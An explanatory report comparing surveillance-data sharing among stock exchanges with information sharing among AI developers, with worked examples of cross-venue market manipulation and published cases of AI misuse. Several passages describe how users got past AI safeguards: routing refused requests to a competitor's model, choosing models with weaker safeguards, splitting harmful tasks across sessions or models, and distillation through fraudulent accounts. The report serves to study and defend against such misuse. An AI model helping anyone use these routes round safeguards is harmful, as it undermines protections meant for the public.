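# Information-sharing agreements among AI developers, and the example of financial market surveillance

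## Trading venues, AI providers and what each can see

Under information-sharing agreements, AI developers tell one another about weaknesses in their models and about people who try to misuse them. The leading US developers made the first such agreement, which is voluntary, in March 2025, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members signed it. Stock and derivatives exchanges have a similar, older arrangement. Exchanges around the world share information about trading through the Intermarket Surveillance Group, a cooperative with a written agreement, because a manipulator can act on one market and take the profit on another. An AI user can likewise spread misuse over several services. How far the exchanges' arrangement can guide AI developers depends on what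 the firms in each industry do, what records they hold and who requires them to look for abuse.

### Exchanges, brokers and regulators

An exchange is an organised market to which people send orders to buy or sell securities (shares, bonds, options and the like) or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a share index). An order states what someone wants to buy or sell, how much of it and usually at what price. A trade happens when the exchange's computers match a buy order with a sell order. "Trading venue" is a wider term that covers exchanges and any other organised system that does the same job. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, registers securities exchanges and lists 28 of them. Traders therefore have many places to send an order, even though, judging by their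 names, 21 of the exchanges belong to four groups (Cboe, Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and MIAX).

Most investors reach an exchange through a broker, a firm that carries out transactions for other people. A dealer trades for its own account. Many firms do both, so US regulators use the term "broker-dealer". A broker-dealer must generally register with the SEC and join a self-regulatory organisation before it opens for business, according to the SEC's *Guide to Broker-Dealer Registration* (2008). Self-regulatory organisations are private bodies with a legal duty to police their members. They include all the national securities exchanges and FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees more than 3,400 broker-dealer firms.

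Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, an exchange must make its members comply with securities law and with its own rules, unless it has a reasonable justification or excuse. If it fails to do so, the SEC may censure it, restrict its activities, suspend its registration for up to twelve months or revoke it. The SEC may also remove an officer who, without reasonable justification, did not enforce the rules.

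Market surveillance is the daily work of carrying out that duty. CME Group, which runs four futures exchanges, divides this work among several teams, according to its *Market Regulation*. A surveillance team compares futures prices with prices in the underlying physical markets and reviews the size of each participant's position. Investigators look into suspected violations by analysing data, collecting documents and, where necessary, interviewing traders. Another team looks for anomalies in the audit trail, the record that trading and clearing firms submit, because investigators need an accurate record to reconstruct what happened. Enforcement staff negotiate settlements or prosecute cases before a disciplinary committee.

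Computers do most of the initial screening. FINRA processes up to 600 billion transactions a day and runs hundreds of surveillance algorithms over trade data, according to its *Technology* page. An alert is only a reason to look further. In *Expanding Rapid Remediation*, FINRA's head of surveillance, Feral Talib, writes that most of the issues his teams identify at member firms are inadvertent. In one of his examples, a firm labelled an institutional customer's account as the firm's own and so misreported about 30 million events. The mistake mattered because several surveillance patterns use that label to select which orders to examine.

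If an alert still needs investigating after a first review, staff need to know who was behind the trades. They have long depended on brokers for this information. The SEC described the procedure for requesting it in a 2001 rule. The procedure is known as "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper forms the SEC once posted to firms. Brokers have ten business days to supply all trades in a given security over a given period, both their customers' and their own. Cameron Funkhouser, then a senior FINRA official, told Markets Media that his investigators look at "who traded and when, down to the customer level", and at which accounts made money.

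### Developers, cloud hosts and resellers

On the AI side, the developer trains a model and usually sells access to it. People use the model through a chat website or app, while customers' software sends requests and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). The developer may also let a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power, offer the model to the host's own customers. A reseller buys access from a developer or a host and sells it on, sometimes inside its own product. "AI provider" covers all of these firms. A user may therefore be two or three companies removed from the developer, much as an investor trades through a broker. But resellers have no equivalent of FINRA, which brokers must join before they start trading.

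Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, gives a fairly complete inventory of what a provider holds on a consumer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, collected a name, email address and phone number at sign-up, and payment details from those who bought something. It kept users' prompts and the model's outputs. It also received the IP address (the network address from which a device connects) and the location it implies, the type of device and browser, the time zone, and the dates and times of use. The policy allowed the company to use all of these data to investigate fraud and abuse.

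AI providers, like trading venues, begin monitoring usage with software. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic automatically scans prompts and responses to enforce its safety policies, and described this as typical of the industry. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic removed the user's identifier from flagged text before using the text to train its detection systems, but could reconnect the two to act against the person responsible.

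Misuse teams work with more than the text of conversations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query Claude and train their own models on the answers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic traced the accounts partly by correlating IP addresses and using request metadata (data about a request other than its text) and indicators of shared infrastructure. In some cases, according to TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude*, other companies in the industry had observed the same actors and corroborated the finding.

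AI providers also cannot see everything. Anthropic's 2024 policy did not apply to data the company processed on behalf of business customers. If an employer gives its staff Claude accounts, or a firm builds an app on Claude, that business controls the data and sets the policy for it. Anthropic may then receive thousands of requests from one corporate account and have little idea how many people wrote them. If someone downloads a publicly released model and runs it on a private computer, no provider has any record of its use.

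### One actor, several sets of records

Exchanges and AI providers each keep records of the activity on their own systems, so misconduct split across several firms can go unnoticed even if every firm is careful. A trader can buy options on one exchange and then push up the price of the underlying share on another, where the purchases may look like ordinary demand. Someone who wants help that AI companies prohibit can break the task into harmless-looking pieces, give each piece to a different company's model, and open a new account whenever one is closed.

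Stock markets have at least a rough measure of how often suspicious activity involves more than one exchange or broker-dealer. In Behavox's *FINRA on Algo Compliance, CAT, and the Future of Supervision and Surveillance*, an undated piece on the compliance-software vendor's website, a FINRA official said that about 90 per cent of alerts involved more than one exchange and about 70 per cent involved more than one broker-dealer. The alerts came from surveillance for abusive trading algorithms and other violations. I would treat the 90 per cent figure with caution.

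Brokers routinely split honest orders among exchanges to get the best price, so much of that figure may reflect ordinary trading across many venues. An alert is also not a proven violation. Still, FINRA could calculate the figure because, under contracts with the exchanges, it received 99.9 per cent of the data on US-listed shares. No organisation receives the usage records of all AI providers, and the share of AI misuse that crosses from one provider to another is unknown.

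### How trades differ from prompts

The most obvious difference between trading venues and AI providers is the form of their records. A trade record has a few fields, such as the asset, quantity, price, time and account, and two exchanges can combine such records to calculate a trader's position. A prompt is free text, and a person can word the same request in many ways and in any language. Its meaning may also depend on a purpose that the provider cannot observe, since a toxicology student and a poisoner can ask the same question. Prompts also have no price. Funkhouser's investigators could check which accounts made money, but any gain from misusing an AI model arises outside the provider's records.

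A second difference, though smaller than people sometimes suppose, is how routinely brokers and AI providers check their customers' identities. US law requires a broker to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number from each person who opens an account, and a firm that cannot verify them may have to refuse or close the account, according to FINRA's *Customer Identification Program Notice*. AI providers ask for proof of identity only in some cases. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits requests for a government document to "a few use cases", and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes them as occasional. The practice may be spreading. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes that took effect in July 2026, including a notice that the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity. Those changes apply to consumer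 accounts, not to the company's developer platform, where programs send requests through the API.

AI accounts are rarely strictly anonymous, since most are linked to an email address and many to a phone number or payment card. But none of these establishes a legal identity as a broker's checks do, and the 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggest that an organised group can acquire them in bulk. A manipulator can also get round a broker's checks by trading through relatives or shell companies, though this takes more trouble. Identity documents are the best identifiers but also the hardest to share. Anthropic tells users who submit a passport or driving licence that the document stays with the company and its verification contractor unless legal process compels disclosure.

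Prompts are more private than trades. Records of share purchases, which regulators have collected for decades, disclose a person's investments, but prompts may contain medical worries, unpublished source code or details of a quarrel with a spouse. Prompts can also disappear sooner. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the company normally removed a conversation from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it, so an investigator who learned of a suspect from another provider two months after the deletion could find the evidence gone.

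A stock exchange is required by statute to police its members and can lose its registration if it does not. An AI provider acts mostly under its own terms of use, the contract a customer accepts on opening an account. Anthropic complained that the three laboratories had broken its terms of service and its regional restrictions. Its 2024 policy justified investigating abuse by citing the company's legitimate interests and its legal obligations, including a duty to cooperate with authorities, which is narrower than a general duty to detect misuse. Two US stock exchanges apply the same securities law, whereas two AI providers may have different rules, so conduct that gets an account closed at one company may be permitted at another. A warning passed between providers therefore has to include what the user did as well as the fact of the ban.

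### Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI safety often confuse. One of these, information sharing, is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It is generally voluntary, goes in several directions, and usually takes place before anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer shares information when it discovers a new jailbreak (a way of wording prompts so that a model ignores its safeguards) and tells its competitors about it.

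Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice from a company to a government body that a defined event has occurred. A law or an order usually requires it. If an attacker used the jailbreak to cause harm serious enough to meet the legal definition, the developer's notice to the authority would be an incident report. Incident response is the work of containing the event, limiting the damage and recovering. In the same example, the developer's staff would close the attacker's accounts, repair the safeguard and work out how it had failed.

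Surveillance sharing between exchanges does not fit neatly into this scheme. It takes place between peers, like information sharing, but it supplies records for investigations and can include customers' names. Much of the information the Forum has in mind concerns methods and weaknesses, although its list also includes "potential threat actors". An AI counterpart to the exchanges' practice would therefore have to let one company ask another about a particular account, not only share general knowledge.

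The Frontier Model Forum also wants to keep sharing firmly separate from reporting. It argues that companies will hold back if telling a competitor about a near-miss can trigger a legal duty to report it, and that voluntary channels suit near-misses and early warnings better than mandatory ones. The Forum's members have an interest in this separation because the reporting duties would fall on them, but the reasoning about incentives is plausible. The Forum stated that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting in slides of the same title for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May 2026.

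## Market manipulation spread over several trading venues

A market manipulator often needs one position to move a price and another to profit from the move, and the two can be on different venues. A manipulator can also split a single position among several brokers or venues so that no part looks large.

### Moving one price to profit on another

Anyone who can move the price of a share can also change the value of options on it. A trader can buy options that gain if the share rises, then buy the share fast enough to push its price up, collect on the options and sell the shares. The share purchases will probably lose money, because the trader pays inflated prices and the price tends to fall back afterwards. The scheme is still profitable if the options position is much larger than the shareholding.

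Suppose a share trades at $50. In the morning, a trader on venue B buys call options on 5 million shares for $0.50 per share. The options give the trader the right to buy the shares at $50 and expire at the close of trading that day. In the last half hour, the trader buys 1 million shares on venue A at an average of $51.50, and the share closes at $52.50. The trader sells the shares the next morning as the price drops.

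| | Shares on venue A | Calls on venue B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 million shares | Calls on 5 million shares |
| Average cost per share | $51.50 | $0.50 |
| Received per share | $50.50 | $2.50 |
| Result | $1 million loss | $10 million gain |

Surveillance staff at venue A see a customer who bought heavily near the close and lost $1 million by the next day. They may look into it, since such buying is a familiar warning sign, but they will struggle to find a motive. Staff at venue B see a customer who made $10 million when a share rose. They might suspect that the customer had inside information and spend weeks looking for a leak that did not happen.

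An investigator with both sets of records can see that one customer bought the calls first and then drove up the share price, for a net profit of $9 million. Every extra dollar on the closing price added $5 million to the value of the calls, which explains why the trader was willing to overpay for shares. The shares were not a hedge, a position meant to offset losses on another, because both positions gained when the price rose. The records do not prove what the trader intended. Someone who thought the company was undervalued might buy both shares and calls, but would have little reason to rush to buy the shares at the close and sell them all the next morning.

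### Deceptive orders and split orders

A trader can also move a price without buying or selling much. In "spoofing", a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. Suppose a trader wants to buy copper futures cheaply on venue B. The trader places large sell orders on venue A, slightly above the current price. Other traders and their algorithms treat these orders as a sign that the price is about to fall, so they lower their own prices on both venues. The trader then buys on B and cancels the orders on A.

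Staff at venue A see cancelled orders and no profit, while staff at venue B see an ordinary purchase. Cancellation is weak evidence, since honest traders routinely cancel orders as prices change. The suspicious pattern is large orders that repeatedly appear on one venue and are cancelled after a small purchase on the other.

In 2018, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, settled a case of this kind with the trading firm Victory Asset and one of its traders. The CFTC found that the trader had used deceptive orders across two copper markets whose prices move together, COMEX in New York and the London Metal Exchange.

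Traders also split orders for a different reason, to avoid attention. Surveillance software commonly raises an alert when an account passes a threshold, such as a share of the day's trading. If the threshold is 10 per cent, a trader responsible for 20 per cent can place a quarter of the orders through each of four brokers. A broker that sees only its own customers will then see an account with 5 per cent of the day's trading. An exchange receives the orders from all four brokers but may not know that they come from one person. The trader can also spread the orders over several exchanges. Splitting can conceal either leg of the schemes described above.

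### India's case against Jane Street

The largest recent case of alleged manipulation across linked markets comes from India. On 3 July 2025 the national securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), accused four companies in the US trading group Jane Street of manipulating share indices to profit on options. SEBI made the accusation in an interim order, before hearing the firm's defence. The National Stock Exchange of India circulated the order to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

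All the trades took place on one exchange, the NSE, which runs separate markets for shares, futures and options. Investigators could therefore obtain the records of every trade from one place. The trades were real, and SEBI did not accuse the firm of placing orders it meant to cancel.

Most of the alleged manipulation involved Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. On days when Bank Nifty options expired, trading in them far exceeded trading in the shares. On 17 January 2024, SEBI calculated, options turnover was 353 times share turnover, counting each option as the amount of the index that would gain or lose as much from a small price change. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options that day, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. A firm with enough money could therefore try to move the index by trading in the fairly small share market and profit in the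 much larger options market.

SEBI examined 17 January most closely because it was the firm's most profitable day in these options. The index opened sharply lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth 43.7 billion rupees (about $515 million at the July 2025 exchange rate). It accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of the value traded in almost all of the shares apart from HDFC Bank. Over the same period, it sold call options and bought put options, which gain value when the index falls. These trades added a bearish position equivalent to 321 billion rupees of the index, 7.3 times the value of the shares and futures.

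From 11:49 until the close, Jane Street sold nearly everything it had bought that morning, and the index ended the day lower. The firm lost 616 million rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.35 billion on the options. SEBI alleged that the morning purchases had propped up the index, leading other traders to overpay for calls and sell puts too cheaply, and that the later sales had then pushed it down.

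SEBI reported that this pattern occurred on 15 days. On six others, three of them in May 2025, it alleged a simpler scheme called "extended marking the close", in which the firm traded heavily near the end of the day to move the index in favour of options it already held. SEBI put the unlawful gains across all 21 days at 48.4 billion rupees, or $570 million according to Fortune (2025), and refused to deduct the losses on shares and futures. It ordered the firm to place the full sum in escrow and barred it from trading until it did so.

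#### How SEBI detected the trades

SEBI began examining Jane Street's trades after the press reported in April 2024 that the firm was suing over the alleged theft of a secret trading strategy for Indian options. In July SEBI asked the NSE to examine the trades too, and the exchange submitted its report in November. In December SEBI noticed unusual volatility on expiry days and set up a team to investigate. By February 2025 the team had concluded that the firm appeared to be breaking the rules, and the NSE sent a warning letter on SEBI's instructions. In May SEBI saw what it considered more of the same trading, and it then issued its order.

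Combined records are of little use unless someone checks them for signs of manipulation. The exchange already had the records of both legs, but it took a lawsuit in another country to prompt the inquiry.

To choose days for study, SEBI ranked the firm's trading days by profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and narrowed them down to expiry days with suspicious trading. This is a sensible way to find manipulation, but it cannot show how often the same pattern lost money. If it often lost money, the trades would look more like a routine strategy. SEBI wrote that profits were only a guide to where to look, and that the firm's other trading days remained to be investigated.

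Another problem is that SEBI's measure of how far Jane Street moved prices does not show where the index would have been without the firm. SEBI compared the price of each of the firm's trades with the last price before it and added up the differences. For the morning of 17 January, this gave an upward push of about 49,000 points from Jane Street and a slightly larger downward push from everyone else, on an index that stood near 46,500. The totals are still good evidence that the firm bought aggressively.

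#### Jane Street's defence and the position in late 2026

Jane Street denies manipulation. In August 2024 it told SEBI that the trades served to "remove unwanted delta", meaning to reduce its exposure to movements in the index. A fuller explanation is arbitrage, profiting from a price difference between two versions of the same thing. *Sebi's Jane Street order* (Mukherjee, 2025), a column in the Indian newspaper Mint, points out that on 17 January option prices implied a higher index than share prices did. An arbitrageur would buy the cheaper shares and sell the index through options, as Jane Street did that morning, but would also have to sell the shares by the close, when the options expired.

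The two sides of an arbitrage should roughly match, but Jane Street's options position grew by 277 billion rupees more than its holdings of shares and futures. Arbitrage might explain some of the trading, but it does not by itself explain such a large bet on a fall.

In September 2026 the firm also told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI's decisions, that earlier reviews by the NSE and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If that account of the reviews is accurate, people with access to the same trades reached opposite conclusions about them.

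The trading ban ended once the firm had deposited the money. A direction to refrain from fraudulent trading did not lapse with the deposit, according to SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). Since then the two sides have been arguing about evidence. Jane Street wants order logs with the times, prices, quantities and counterparties of trades. SEBI called the amount of data "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). It also argued that the counterparties' names were irrelevant because it had not alleged collusion with them. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, as Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported. More than fifteen months after the interim order, SEBI said the case was still under investigation.

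### What investigators have to prove

To prove such a scheme, investigators must first show that the same beneficial owner (the person or group that ultimately controls an account and gains from it) was behind both legs. This was easy in the Jane Street case. SEBI identified the companies by the janestreet.com domain they gave when opening trading accounts, then confirmed the link from company accounts and a disclosure on FINRA's website.

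The link mattered because the group's companies handled different parts of the trading. Indian rules bar foreign portfolio investors from buying and selling the same shares within a day, so an Indian subsidiary carried out those trades. Between January 2023 and March 2025, that subsidiary lost 2.9 billion rupees on shares, while the group's Singapore company made 314 billion rupees on index options. Manipulators who hide behind relatives or shell companies will not use a common domain, so investigators have to trace payments, addresses and devices.

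Investigators also need exact times, because the sequence of events distinguishes a manipulator from someone who merely reacted to a price. On 17 January, Jane Street's last purchase of bank futures came at 11:46:59 and its first sale at 11:49:15, so records accurate to the minute would have shown the reversal. But a deceptive order may last less than a second. If the clocks at two exchanges differ by more than that, an investigator cannot tell whether the trader cancelled the order before or after buying on the other venue.

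Finally, investigators need to know the size and direction of the trader's positions on both venues. SEBI treated the losses on shares and futures as a sign of fraud, quoting a ruling by India's Supreme Court that "Nobody intentionally trades for loss." That is too strong as a general rule, because a hedge is supposed to lose money when the main position gains. A loss on one venue is persuasive evidence only when investigators can compare it with what the trader held on the other. Even then, they usually have to infer intent. SEBI did so on the "preponderance of probability", meaning that manipulation was more likely than any innocent explanation.

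## Misuse spread over several AI providers

A market manipulator trades on several venues to move a price on one and profit from it on another. People who misuse AI models use several providers for other reasons. Some want more answers than one account can supply, or need to replace an account that a company has closed. Others want the best model for each part of a job, or a model that will do what another has refused.

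Published cases fall into four kinds. A user may hold many accounts at one provider, which has all the records but may not realise that the accounts are linked. The same campaign may run at several providers, so that each sees only part of it. A user may also split the steps of a task among different companies' models, so that a provider may see a step without knowing its purpose. Finally, a user banned by one company may continue at another that does not know about the ban. Many of the best-documented examples are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

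### Many accounts at one provider

In Bangladesh, one person ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts. The operator's software requested material in fixed batches and produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories favouring the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024. Anthropic found the operation through its own investigations and needed no help from other companies because all the text came from Claude. However, the operator probably took the accompanying image prompts to another company's model.

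Some linked accounts are more suspect than others. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russia-based team that was writing software for armed drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest known cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that distil another developer's model to build a competing product. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat this as a breach of their terms of service.

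In February 2026, Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers. The accounts had produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent.

The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in ordinary work. The prompts also looked harmless. In one example Anthropic gave, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic's investigators became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

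Investigators then had to work out which accounts belonged together and who was behind them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, which linked them. Request metadata then led investigators to particular researchers at the company. In Moonshot's case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

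Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders cannot check them because it did not publish the metadata. Some accounts may also have served more than one customer. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers and had much higher counts for some of them. The figures below are minimums.

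| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Zhipu | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
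| SenseTime | not accused | no figure |

These numbers are a poor measure of growth because they cover different periods and different types of exchange. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models'. They kept some of those exchanges for training, but part of the September total may be only unauthorised resale.

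The Alibaba figure also rose quickly. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, an average of 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but its investigators may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after sending the letter.

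### The same developers at other companies

OpenAI complained before Anthropic did. On 12 February 2026, it sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, saying it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees "developing methods to circumvent OpenAI's access restrictions", according to a Reuters report in The News. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026).

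Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out on the same day as the memo. Google's analysts had tracked more than 100,000 prompts intended to expose and copy the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's much larger 16 million, which is the total for three campaigns, because Google counted only one type of prompt.

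In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory (2026) accusing six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies said DeepSeek and Moonshot had each used all four model families. Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's September list. That list omits StepFun and includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name.

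The agencies wrote that the companies spread their requests over several providers "to avoid single-point detection" and to copy the best features of each model. A developer with only the second motive would also use several providers, much as an honest broker sends orders to several exchanges.

In the advisory, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The mistake does not undermine the general finding, which agrees with what three companies had reported separately, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates.

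The accused companies have offered little defence against these claims. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, and none of the three developers that Anthropic named in February had replied publicly by the time TechInformed reported the accusation.

Sceptics have mostly questioned how much the campaigns matter. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that the evidence of distillation was strong. But distillation cannot copy a model completely, and Toner thought other factors, including real innovation by Chinese engineers, were at least as important to China's progress. She also warned that stricter detection would probably flag some legitimate customers.

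Others have pointed to the accusers' own conduct and interests. Fortune (2026) discussed the complaint alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. These points don't make the account data wrong, but they are reasons to want independent confirmation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since begun working together against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the OECD's *US AI Firms Collaborate to Counter Unauthorized Model Distillation by Chinese Companies*.

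### Different models for different jobs

Distillers put similar questions to each company's model. In other operations, each model is used for a different task, and a provider may have no reason to think that the task given to its model is harmful.

One example is a dating fraud that Anthropic discovered in April 2026. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages. The other profiles belonged to paid workers, who made video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the apps were genuine. A small model from another company suggested replies for the workers and rated the attractiveness of faces. An image-editing model produced pictures for the personas.

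Even Anthropic, which supplied the largest part, could not have recognised the fraud from a single conversation, because the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. A company that only edited portraits would have had even less evidence. Anthropic probably learned how the parts fitted together because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps. It banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies, but did not report whether any of them had already noticed the fraud.

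Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, divided its work in a similar way. To train a model in cybersecurity, it wrote hacking puzzles for other models to solve. It first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It then used another US company's leading model to solve the puzzles and an older Claude model to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff chose these two models because they considered the safeguards weaker.

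Anthropic could see part of a campaign against a competitor because Zhipu used Claude to grade the competitor's answers. If Zhipu had used its own model, Anthropic would have seen little more than the failed attempt on Fable.

### Going elsewhere after a refusal or a ban

In May 2026, Anthropic's screening software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The developer had set up the platform to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

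The competitor presumably saw no sign that Claude would have refused those requests. A refusal is therefore useful information for other providers, although it does not prove bad intent. Such research can also help scientists develop vaccines, and Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant harm.

Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator was using Claude again within days. Alibaba also quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000. Both returned to the same provider. There is less evidence that banned users move to a rival.

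The closest example is an influence operation in Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its own platform. Anthropic then searched its records and found the operation on Claude. One person was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous opinions from ordinary Kenyans. Some praised the energy minister, and others claimed that the opposition alliance was falling apart. The operator used the same template to advertise shops, so a provider could easily have mistaken the operation for marketing.

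It is unclear whether the operator turned to Claude after a ban by OpenAI or was already using both companies' models. The case shows that a tip from one developer can lead another to misuse it had missed. The benefit here was probably small, since Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached a real audience. Tips also come from outside the industry. A research group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

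### Combining models that are safe on their own

People can also divide a task so that no provider's model gives a harmful answer. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt demonstrated this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that complied but lacked the skill to do the work well. In some tests a person divided the task, and in others the weak model did. The capable model solved difficult but harmless parts, and the weak model used the answers to complete the harmful task.

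The researchers tried this with insecure code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets. In one coding test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 per cent of the time, while neither exceeded 3 per cent alone. Developers have since replaced both models, so these percentages do not apply to current ones. Today's freely downloadable models are much more capable than Llama 2, so they need less help with many tasks but can also do more with any help they get.

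This is a harder problem for information sharing than the dating fraud or the Kenyan posts. The capable model's provider sees only harmless requests, so it has no alert to share. The weak model may run on a private computer, where no provider can see its use. Companies could exchange every alert they raised and still miss the scheme, unless other evidence led them to look at that user's harmless requests.

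Dividing a task can help a user get past safeguards even when every piece goes to the same company. Anthropic described an Iranian user developing surveillance software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less reliable when the user broke the work into smaller sessions. If the user had spread those sessions over several providers, each provider would have had fewer pieces to put together.

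Some users already combine Claude with models they run themselves. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system relied on models installed on the service's own computers. Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in use.

Distillation may offer another way to turn harmless answers into a harmful capability. Anthropic found that a model trained on a leading model's answers could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when those answers contained little about either subject. It attributed this to the new model picking up general reasoning skills. Anthropic published no figures with this finding, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, a provider that blocked every dangerous question could still be supplying much of what a distiller needs.

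### How often misuse crosses providers

No public count shows what share of AI misuse involves more than one company. The millions of exchanges in the distillation reports are traffic at single providers, and Anthropic describes the cases in its threat report as notable and novel ones that "aren't typical misuse".

The published cases could overstate or understate how often misuse involves several providers. Companies tend to publicise elaborate operations, which may make such misuse look more common than it is. They also report only what they catch. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operation from OpenAI, and of Zhipu's use of another company's model because Claude was grading the answers. Without a tip or a chance overlap like these, a company might close an account and record the case as misuse of its own model alone.

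A better estimate would come from taking a random sample of accounts that one provider had banned for misuse and checking how many of their owners also had accounts at another. Neither provider could do this from its own records alone.

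## Agreements by which exchanges share surveillance data

In 1981 the major US securities exchanges formed the Intermarket Surveillance Group (ISG) so that they could ask one another for trading records. Options and other products linked to shares were multiplying, and an exchange's own records no longer covered everything its staff needed to check. US exchanges have since also handed some of their surveillance to FINRA and built a common database of orders and trades. National regulators have separate agreements for obtaining records from other countries.

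### The Intermarket Surveillance Group

According to the Intermarket Surveillance Group's *Overview*, futures exchanges and organisations outside the United States could join the group as affiliates from 1990, and a revised agreement in 2008 gave all members the same status. Members now come from North America, Europe, Asia, the Middle East and Australia.

No regulator oversees the group, and its executive committee decides which exchanges may join. Fees mainly pay for an online portal and for meetings at least twice a year. At the meetings, surveillance staff compare cases and methods and get to know the people they may later ask for help.

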